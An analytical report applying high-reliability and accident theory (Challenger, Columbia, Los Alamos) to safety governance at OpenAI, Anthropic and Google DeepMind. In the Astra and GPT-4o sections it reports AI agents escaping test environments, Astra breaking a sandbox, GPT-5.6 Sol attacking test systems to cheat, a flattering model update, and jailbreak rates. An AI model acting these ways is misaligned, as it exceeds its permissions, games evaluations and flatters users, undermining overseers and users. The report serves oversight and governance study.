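Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate the principles with a controlled burn that went wrong. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico set fire to 300 acres of a national monument to clear dead wood. The fire burned more actively than they had planned for. Around midnight, Mike Powell, who was in charge, sent the exhausted part of his crew down the mountain, which left six people. At 3 am he asked the regional dispatcher for 20 fresh firefighters by 7. The dispatcher couldn't approve this and told him to wait for a supervisor, who came in at 7. When the two sides finally talked, the dispatch office said it could release people only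 for a fire that had escaped. Powell's side replied, "No, I'm trying to prevent it from becoming an escaped fire." The new crew arrived at 11, and the fire escaped at 1 pm. Two days later, high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it burned down 235 homes.

Powell's request needed approval from people who knew less about the fire than he did, and their rule in effect prevented them from helping until the disaster had begun. The crew had also planned for an easier fire because Powell, though he made no mistake in applying the rating scale, had used the wrong one. Someone had posted that scale online, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by applying a capability threshold carefully without checking whether it measures the right thing.

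Deference to expertise can itself be risky. Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, took over from Powell that morning, and Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others watched the fire less closely because they trusted him to notice anything wrong. Weick and Sutcliffe chose the case after the fire, so it illustrates the principles but can't show that following them would have saved the town.

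### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good organisation cannot make some technologies safe. His theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before people have time to understand it. In a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into an accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal", even though they may be rare, because they result from the system's design.

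Perrow's main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings misled the operators about the state of the reactor. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). He also warned that backup devices add complexity and can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. If he is right, better channels for warnings will be of limited help, because before a normal accident there may be nobody who knows enough to give a warning.

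Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in a record that had looked like a success for high reliability, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the linked alarm to signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The alarm system was a safety device, so the case fits Perrow's warning about backups. Sagan also argued that military organisations had reasons to hide close calls or present them as proof that the safeguards worked, which made it harder to learn from them.

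Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could equally show how well the defences held. They also find that Perrow's theory predicts accident rates poorly. Airliners, which he classed as complex and tightly coupled, have very few accidents, while mining, which he ranked as fairly simple, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. Engineers can also choose looser coupling, as in air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. According to the abstract of *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to Perrow, he still held that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems were inevitable whether or not an organisation followed high-reliability practices.

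The reply to Perrow also weakens the theory he was attacking. If air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, its good record doesn't prove that culture can make a tightly coupled technology safe.

Leveson and colleagues' more basic complaint is that high-reliability theory confuses reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires, with safety, which means that a system doesn't cause unacceptable losses. According to investigators, NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software, as its specification required, treated a normal burst of signals from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown, and the engines shut down while the craft was still falling. If so, the lander was lost even though every part worked. An AI developer could likewise carry out every step of its safety framework reliably and still release a dangerous model.

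Roberts accepts some of the criticism. Most studies still pick organisations that the researchers believe are reliable, so they can't show that less reliable organisations lack the same habits. She also acknowledges that researchers disagree on a definition, though she thinks the criteria Rochlin proposed in 1993 set fairly clear boundaries. One is that the organisation can't easily trade a little safety for a little more output. Most AI developers don't meet this criterion, because they can shorten a round of testing, usually without consequence.

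### Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work in the cold. Their data were patchy. The coldest earlier launch had damaged the seals badly, but gas had also leaked past them on a warm day. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said only that the cold was "away from goodness", because he could not quantify the danger.

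NASA's managers challenged the analysis. Thiokol's team left the call to confer, and one of its executives told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The company then recommended the launch, although its engineers still objected. Nobody told the NASA officials who made the final decision that there had been an argument. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died.

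Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night launching was in effect the default. The engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't do that with the data they had.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger to what she called the normalisation of deviance. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers first found some, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and slightly worse damage then seemed acceptable too. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Everybody followed the procedures, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham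 et al., 2026) therefore concludes that adding more procedures is unlikely to be enough to stop the process.

The shuttle's earlier successes were weak evidence that it was safe. *Challenger* was on the programme's 25th mission. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38 per cent. Leveson and colleagues note that managers also expected the backup O-ring seal to hold if the first one failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

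In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had good pictures, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem. They described the strike as "almost in-family". Weick and Sutcliffe explain that "in-family" meant a largely understood kind of event. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. During the return to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

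The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA had again expected engineers to prove a danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. NASA already had an outside safety panel, but it could only advise. The board called for an independent technical authority inside NASA. This authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

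With such an authority, a programme manager who wanted to fly with damaged seals would have needed permission from someone whose budget didn't depend on the launch date. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is perhaps even more useful, since NASA dismissed both warnings largely because it had decided that the damage was familiar.

A safety body that is formally independent can also lose its independence in practice. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation which found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. A technical authority at an AI company would risk a similar loss of independence if it depended on the product teams for all its test results.

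### What AI developers lack

The classic high-reliability organisations understood their technology almost completely. Leveson and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini, two early proponents of the theory, who wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major technical changes in nearly 75 years. Rochlin and colleagues put more emphasis on those changes, describing the arrival of jets and the angled deck as a complete relearning of the work. But the Navy had decades to absorb them, while AI developers replace their main models within months. A carrier's crew changes constantly, but newcomers can learn a stable job from experienced colleagues. At an AI company the technology changes as well as the staff, so no one has long experience of the newest model.

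Carrier crews also get far more feedback. They make 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment, whereas David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI. Ten thousand landings without a crash would show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per landing was below about 0.03 per cent, while 12 launches without a disaster would show only that the risk per launch was below about 22 per cent. Even that limit assumes every launch carries the same risk, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

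People on a flight deck know what a correct landing looks like, so they can spot a wrong one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is an anomaly or just how the system normally works. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but the GPT-4o testers had no agreed standard to compare the update with.

The organisations in the original studies rarely had to choose between safety and their main purpose. A carrier in peacetime loses little by cancelling flying in bad weather. Leveson and colleagues found only one clear case of an organisation that always put safety first, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to stop submarines from flooding. It had not lost a submarine to a failed hull in 45 years, but it has a narrow task and no competitors. NASA's experience was more typical. Before the *Columbia* accident, its shuttle staff received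 screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

Even good organisations suffer if this protection weakens. Rochlin and colleagues watched one aircraft carrier lose two weeks of training to save money, and the risks to its crew and equipment visibly rose. They also described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it isn't ready. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the submarine USS *Greeneville* went from high to low reliability within hours when its crew did not question their captain.

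Leveson and colleagues suggest that safety may conflict less with schedule and budget than managers think. In their simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, rushing development caused so much rework that it shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, and it greatly harmed safety. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. This result comes from a model of one space programme, and an AI developer may gain more from rushing because it can sell a product with faults and fix them later.

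### Practices that could still work

The right to stop work transfers best to AI development where stopping is cheap and safe. To use invented figures, suppose that pausing a test of AI agents for an hour costs $2,000, and that an escape from the test environment would do $20 million of damage. Anyone who thinks the chance of an escape is above 1 in 10,000 should pause the test, so a vague feeling is reason enough. If delaying a major launch for a week costs $100 million and the feared harm is $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 1 in 10. A company that doesn't pay for the harm itself will require a higher chance in both cases. A developer could therefore let any employee pause a test or a training run, and use a more demanding rule for launches. It would first have to check that pausing is safe, because an agent that stops halfway through changing a live system could leave it broken.

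Studying small failures doesn't require a stable technology. Major launches are rare, but developers run tests all the time, and near misses in those tests provide some of the feedback that launches can't. A high-reliability organisation would have treated the first escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, as a sign that something was wrong with the whole system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the same preoccupation with failure to research, and would reinforce it with public audits and outside criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check both whether a company has a safety policy and whether it actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. That seems sensible, but a company can write a policy much more easily than it can produce a history of investigated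 near misses.

Barkett and colleagues' proposals are mostly about the burden of proof. Each new generation of models would need its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last one. A release would move from a small group of users to a larger one only if there were positive evidence that the wider release was safe. Before a launch, staff would imagine that it had ended in disaster and write down the decisions that could have caused it. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and people outside the chain of command that wanted the launch would also see the objections. Under this rule, managers would at least have had to respond to the testers' unease about GPT-4o. None of these measures requires frequent feedback or a familiar technology, though they do take time.

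They also want a safety organisation that can halt a deployment and that managers under pressure to ship can't overrule, much like the technical authority the Columbia board proposed. At an AI developer, such a body could own the thresholds in the safety framework and be the only one able to grant exceptions. It can work even when nobody fully understands the technology, because its main job is to refuse to treat the unknown as normal. But it needs a protected budget. If the chief executive can cut its funding after an unwelcome decision, it will have little more independence than the engineers on the *Challenger* call.

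Deference to expertise is harder to copy. When a new model behaves strangely, there may be no expert to defer to, and the person who saw it may know only slightly more than everyone else. A developer can still make sure that this person speaks directly to whoever makes the decision. Redundancy is also difficult, especially if a company uses several copies of one AI model to check each other's work. The copies may share blind spots and fail together, like the two O-rings on Challenger.

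*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies safety science to AI, warns against treating culture as a component a company can install. It says high-reliability organisations spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. A company that copied only the vocabulary, telling staff that safety is everyone's job, might get more referrals like the one that stalled Turner's framework.

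Barkett and colleagues describe their argument as conceptual, and acknowledge that the departures of safety researchers and the changes to safety frameworks could reflect either normalisation of deviance or honest learning. They suggest using timing to distinguish the two. A company that is learning would revise its framework after new information about safety, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen its rules after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Stelling and colleagues found weakened commitments but didn't compare their dates with competitors' actions. An outsider could do so now, because the old and new versions of many frameworks are public.

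## Safety review committees and the final decision

The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident wanted NASA to have a safety authority that the shuttle's managers could not overrule. AI developers have set up review bodies with a similar purpose, but most only advise an executive, who makes the final decision. How much the advice counts depends on rules such as who appoints the reviewers and whether a launch can go ahead while they are still deliberating.

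### A model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

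Before a launch, staff run automated tests on the new model. They use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. Reaching the preset score on a test suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

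The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. The group is not bound by the test scores, since OpenAI wants a judgement based on all the evidence.

When a model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. They treat malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own as separate problems. The SAG can then recommend the launch, request more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants the SAG to keep such proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

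The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

A Critical model needs safeguards during its development as well as before its release. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet written a standard for those safeguards. It committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had one, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

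### Advice without a veto

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so disagreement among members need not delay its recommendation. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, and OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", so a deadlocked or slow committee need not delay a launch. Only one person's approval counts, so this is neither serial nor parallel approval.

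The SAG does more than advise in two earlier steps. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. This second power could matter a good deal, since a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report.

The SAG is much less independent than the authority the *Columbia* board proposed. The person who decides whether to launch also appoints the advisers, accepts the remaining risk and provides the resources for safeguards.

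It can be reasonable to give a committee no veto, because one identifiable person then answers for the result, and that person may know things the committee doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the SAG objects to 80 per cent of dangerous launches and 30 per cent of safe ones. If the chief executive overrules a quarter of its objections at random, the company stops 60 per cent of dangerous launches and 22.5 per cent of safe ones. A chief executive who could recognise false alarms might instead overrule half of the objections to safe launches but only a tenth of those to dangerous ones. The company would then stop 72 per cent of dangerous launches and 15 per cent of safe ones, which may well be better than the 80 and 30 per cent it would stop if the committee had a veto. The power to overrule is useful only if the person who holds it can tell false alarms from justified objections, and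 someone who badly wants the launch is likely to be worse at this.

The board is the last check. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, but OpenAI's rules do not require it to approve a launch beforehand. Reversing a decision after launch can still help if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, as it did with the GPT-4o update. However, withdrawing a model can't undo a cyberattack that has already happened.

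The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The nonprofit's choice of directors therefore affects how well the board can question a launch. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has been an unusually technical appointment, and he can judge the evidence himself if the company shows it to him.

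Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. They can use it to find out whether the leadership followed the recommendation, but only if someone thinks to ask for it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic separates its main safety review from individual launches. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and the riskier internal ones every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report.

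Experts at Anthropic draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The report and feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

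The NASA officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Anthropic's rule about feedback would make such an omission harder, because criticism must be sent with the report to everyone higher up. Critics don't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. But the board and the trust normally receive the criticism only after the decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The RSO approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, and oversees whether safety work gets enough resources. If the chief executive and the RSO must both agree, the RSO in effect has a veto. But Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree. It describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", without saying who designates or can remove this person.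 This matters because the veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace an RSO who uses it.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

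The LTBT gained some powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much for outsiders to judge it. If the report also covers a model capable of automating AI research, Anthropic must then commission an outside review. As under the launch rule, any one of several people can object, but here the objection leads to a review and doesn't stop anything.

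Employees see more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report in full, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to receive the full report. Anthropic restricted access because the company is growing and some information important to the risk assessment is highly sensitive. The full report still goes to many more people than sit on any committee, but employees who don't receive it can no longer check the redacted passages for mistakes.

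### Google DeepMind's unnamed function

In April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described two safety councils at Google DeepMind. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analysed the risks of AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks and recommended safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director Helen King, judged research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Dragan and colleagues described both as advisory or review bodies and did not claim that either could stop a launch.

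The councils' role in decisions about particular models is unclear. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds needs approval before public release and before certain risky internal uses, such as automating AI research. An "appropriate governance function" can give this approval only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify this function, which could be one of the councils, a group of executives or a single manager.

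The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one paragraph long. It calls the company's structure "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member writing in a personal capacity, considers the new version an improvement overall but the governance section thin. The commentary points out that the section doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind may well have detailed rules that it doesn't publish. An employee might know whom to approach, but an outsider can't tell whether the company followed its own procedure.

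| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The leadership appoints the SAG and its chair | Not stated for the RSO | Not stated |
| Advice or veto | Advice | The RSO decides jointly with the chief executive | An unnamed function must accept the risk, and the councils advise |
| If they don't agree | The SAG's chair settles its view, and the leadership can decide without it | Not stated | Not stated |
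| What staff may see | A summary on request | The full Risk Report for at least 200 people, and a lightly redacted one for most others | Not stated |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | Not stated, though the board and LTBT must approve some reports | Not stated |

### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI's most serious use of its process so far concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to cross the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, according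 to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), 27 days after OpenAI first disclosed its concern.

The evidence that Astra is dangerous is fairly detailed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox. It also combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

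The safeguards had to deal with people misusing Astra and with Astra acting without permission. OpenAI trained the model to refuse misuse more reliably, and it now refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal training alone would not stop a persistent attacker, because someone with ten unrelated jailbreaks, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of working, would get at least one past the model about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers to block harmful requests, sets stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and gives the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

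To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though finding no cheating in, say, 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop the model automatically.

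OpenAI's announcement describes the finding about Astra's capabilities, the main safeguards, and the conclusion that these safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It does not mention the SAG, the SSC or the person who made the final decision, so readers can't tell whether the SAG recommended the release, whether its members agreed, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision before 3 September. OpenAI promised further details of its tests in the model's system card, a report that accompanies a launch. The announcement was therefore not meant to be the whole record, but it could easily have included the roles of the people involved.

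It is also unclear how OpenAI applied the April 2025 framework's requirement to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, then continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It may have completed the missing standard by then. *Path to Astra* sets out what the safeguards must achieve but does not mention a revised framework.

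OpenAI declared Astra Critical and safe enough to release in the same announcement. If a halt begins only with a formal Critical finding, and that finding comes only when the safeguards are ready, the halt has no effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a more cautious practice, in which the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August at the latest. However, under the Preparedness Framework, staff should start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and OpenAI evidently did so.

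### How raters score the rules

Stelling and colleagues rated the frontier safety frameworks of 12 developers, and governance made up a quarter of each company's total mark. For governance, they looked for clear decision-makers, people assigned to challenge them, audits, board oversight, a good risk culture and openness. One researcher scored these criteria from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

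Anthropic scored highest, at 49 per cent, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38 and OpenAI at 35. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon scored between 21 and 25, Naver 18, xAI 16, Meta 15, Google DeepMind 12, Magic 10 and Cohere 7. The median was 20. A company that copied the best rule on each point from its competitors would have scored 75, so most developers could improve considerably without inventing new rules. The corresponding figure for analysing and evaluating risks was only 39, probably because developers can learn more from other industries about committees than about testing AI models.

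Independence was the weakest area. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, though G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not among these four.

These scores have limitations. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The raters assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite, and finished before Google DeepMind added its paragraph on governance. They also judged whether a company describes a process, without judging the quality of that process. Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind and Meta almost equal overall scores, but other raters, who also count research and published test results, put Google DeepMind clearly ahead.

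A written commitment can also fail in practice. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public account of a model's tests. An earlier draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. A review committee with no thresholds to apply has much less basis for objecting to a launch.

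### Where a new idea fits

Review committees mainly judge launches. The SAG's work starts when it receives a report on a particular model, and its usual options are to approve the safeguards or to ask for more. A researcher with a better way to detect deception has no model to submit, and nothing obliges the group to consider the idea.

New dangers are especially hard to get onto the agenda. Before OpenAI tracks a risk under the Preparedness Framework, the risk must be plausible, severe, measurable and newly possible because of advanced AI, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement is an obstacle for an employee who proposes that the company learn to measure a new risk. OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that don't yet qualify. It currently includes models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine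 their own safeguards. The SAG receives periodic reviews of this research and can recommend changes, so a new danger can still reach the agenda, but slowly.

The flattering GPT-4o update shows how much the choice of risk categories matters. In mid-April 2025, less than two weeks before the update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies could handle it. Excluding persuasion was defensible for a framework about catastrophes, but the testers who felt that the new model was slightly off had no threshold to cite and no obvious reason to involve the SAG. The later Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

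Changing the rules themselves usually takes a senior sponsor. Only the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel and the executive leadership may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. An ordinary researcher at either company must first persuade one of these people. Anthropic's policy is at least easy to revise, since the company rewrote it in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July.

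Anthropic has another place for ideas in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy against which the company grades its progress. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic wants them to help get work done that needs several teams and conflicts with commercial priorities. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A safeguard on the roadmap has a public goal attached, unlike one proposed only in a promising memo. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council can also consider new ideas, since its task is to recommend safety measures in general, but Dragan and colleagues do not describe how an employee would submit one.

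A launch review can still help an idea that already exists. If the SAG finds a model's safeguards inadequate, the product team has a reason to want better ones and a deadline for adding them. By September, stronger monitoring was part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra. The company has not said whether the two employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach contributed to this change.

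## Where safety staff sit and how an accepted idea gets built

A review committee can ask for a better safeguard, but other people have to build it. How well they build it depends partly on where the company puts its safety staff. Safety staff in a separate team with its own head and budget can report bad news about a model without upsetting the person who decides their pay. But they tend to see the model late, months after most of the decisions that shaped it, and a hurried product team can easily bypass them. Safety staff who sit with the engineers training a model hear about a design before anyone has built it, and they know whom to ask for a change. But their manager wants the model to ship, and after a year of working on it, they may well want that too.

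Companies had this problem long before AI. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School compared six plastics manufacturers in *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967). They used "differentiation" to mean how much a company's research, production and sales departments differed in their goals, time horizons, formality and ways of dealing with people, and "integration" to mean how well those departments worked together.

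The differences were useful, because a research chemist needed to think years ahead while a production manager had to worry about this week's output. In general, the more two departments differed, the more trouble they had cooperating. The most successful companies still had very different departments that cooperated well. They assigned people or teams to link the departments, and the best of these linking staff understood every department's outlook without fully adopting any of them. Managers in those companies also argued out their disagreements instead of smoothing them over. Six companies are too few to prove much, and success may have made cooperation easier.

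If Lawrence and Lorsch are right, an AI developer needs safety staff who think differently from the product team but also take part in its decisions. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but they weren't integrated into the product team's decisions. Moving them into that team might have fixed this, but they might also have gradually come to think like everyone else there. A compromise is to seat a safety researcher with the model team while the head of safety decides her pay and promotion. Having two bosses is awkward, but she can disagree with the model team's boss without risking her career.

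### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has tried several arrangements in three years.

| Team | Its task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on readiness for very advanced AI | It ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI announced it in September 2024 and closed it by February 2026 |
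| Safety Systems | Making models safe and testing for dangerous capabilities | It came under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported its end in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Superalignment closed after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Leike, however, complained that the company's safety culture had lost out to its products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that of about 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He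 thought the others had individually given up. Nobody has published an independent count, and the company's critics and its management may disagree about whom to include.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably mattered less to technical safety than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees, whom OpenAI moved to other teams, and that its purpose was to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. That purpose doesn't suggest a team that researched how to control powerful models, though some reports call it Superalignment's successor.

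The July 2026 merger affected far more of the company's safety work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became the interim head. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes Chen's reasons from his memo and a later statement. He said OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

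This argument is a good one when a decision is hard to reverse. A safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can ask for a filter, but it can hardly ask for different training. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that critics think a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment, so the company gave safety to someone with a background in it.

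She now has to settle conflicts within her own department that two executives might otherwise have taken to Sam Altman. If she decides that an objection isn't worth a two-week delay, her superiors may never learn that anyone objected, as happened at NASA before *Challenger*. OpenAI could avoid this problem and keep most of the benefits of the merger by requiring her to report unresolved safety objections to them along with her decision.

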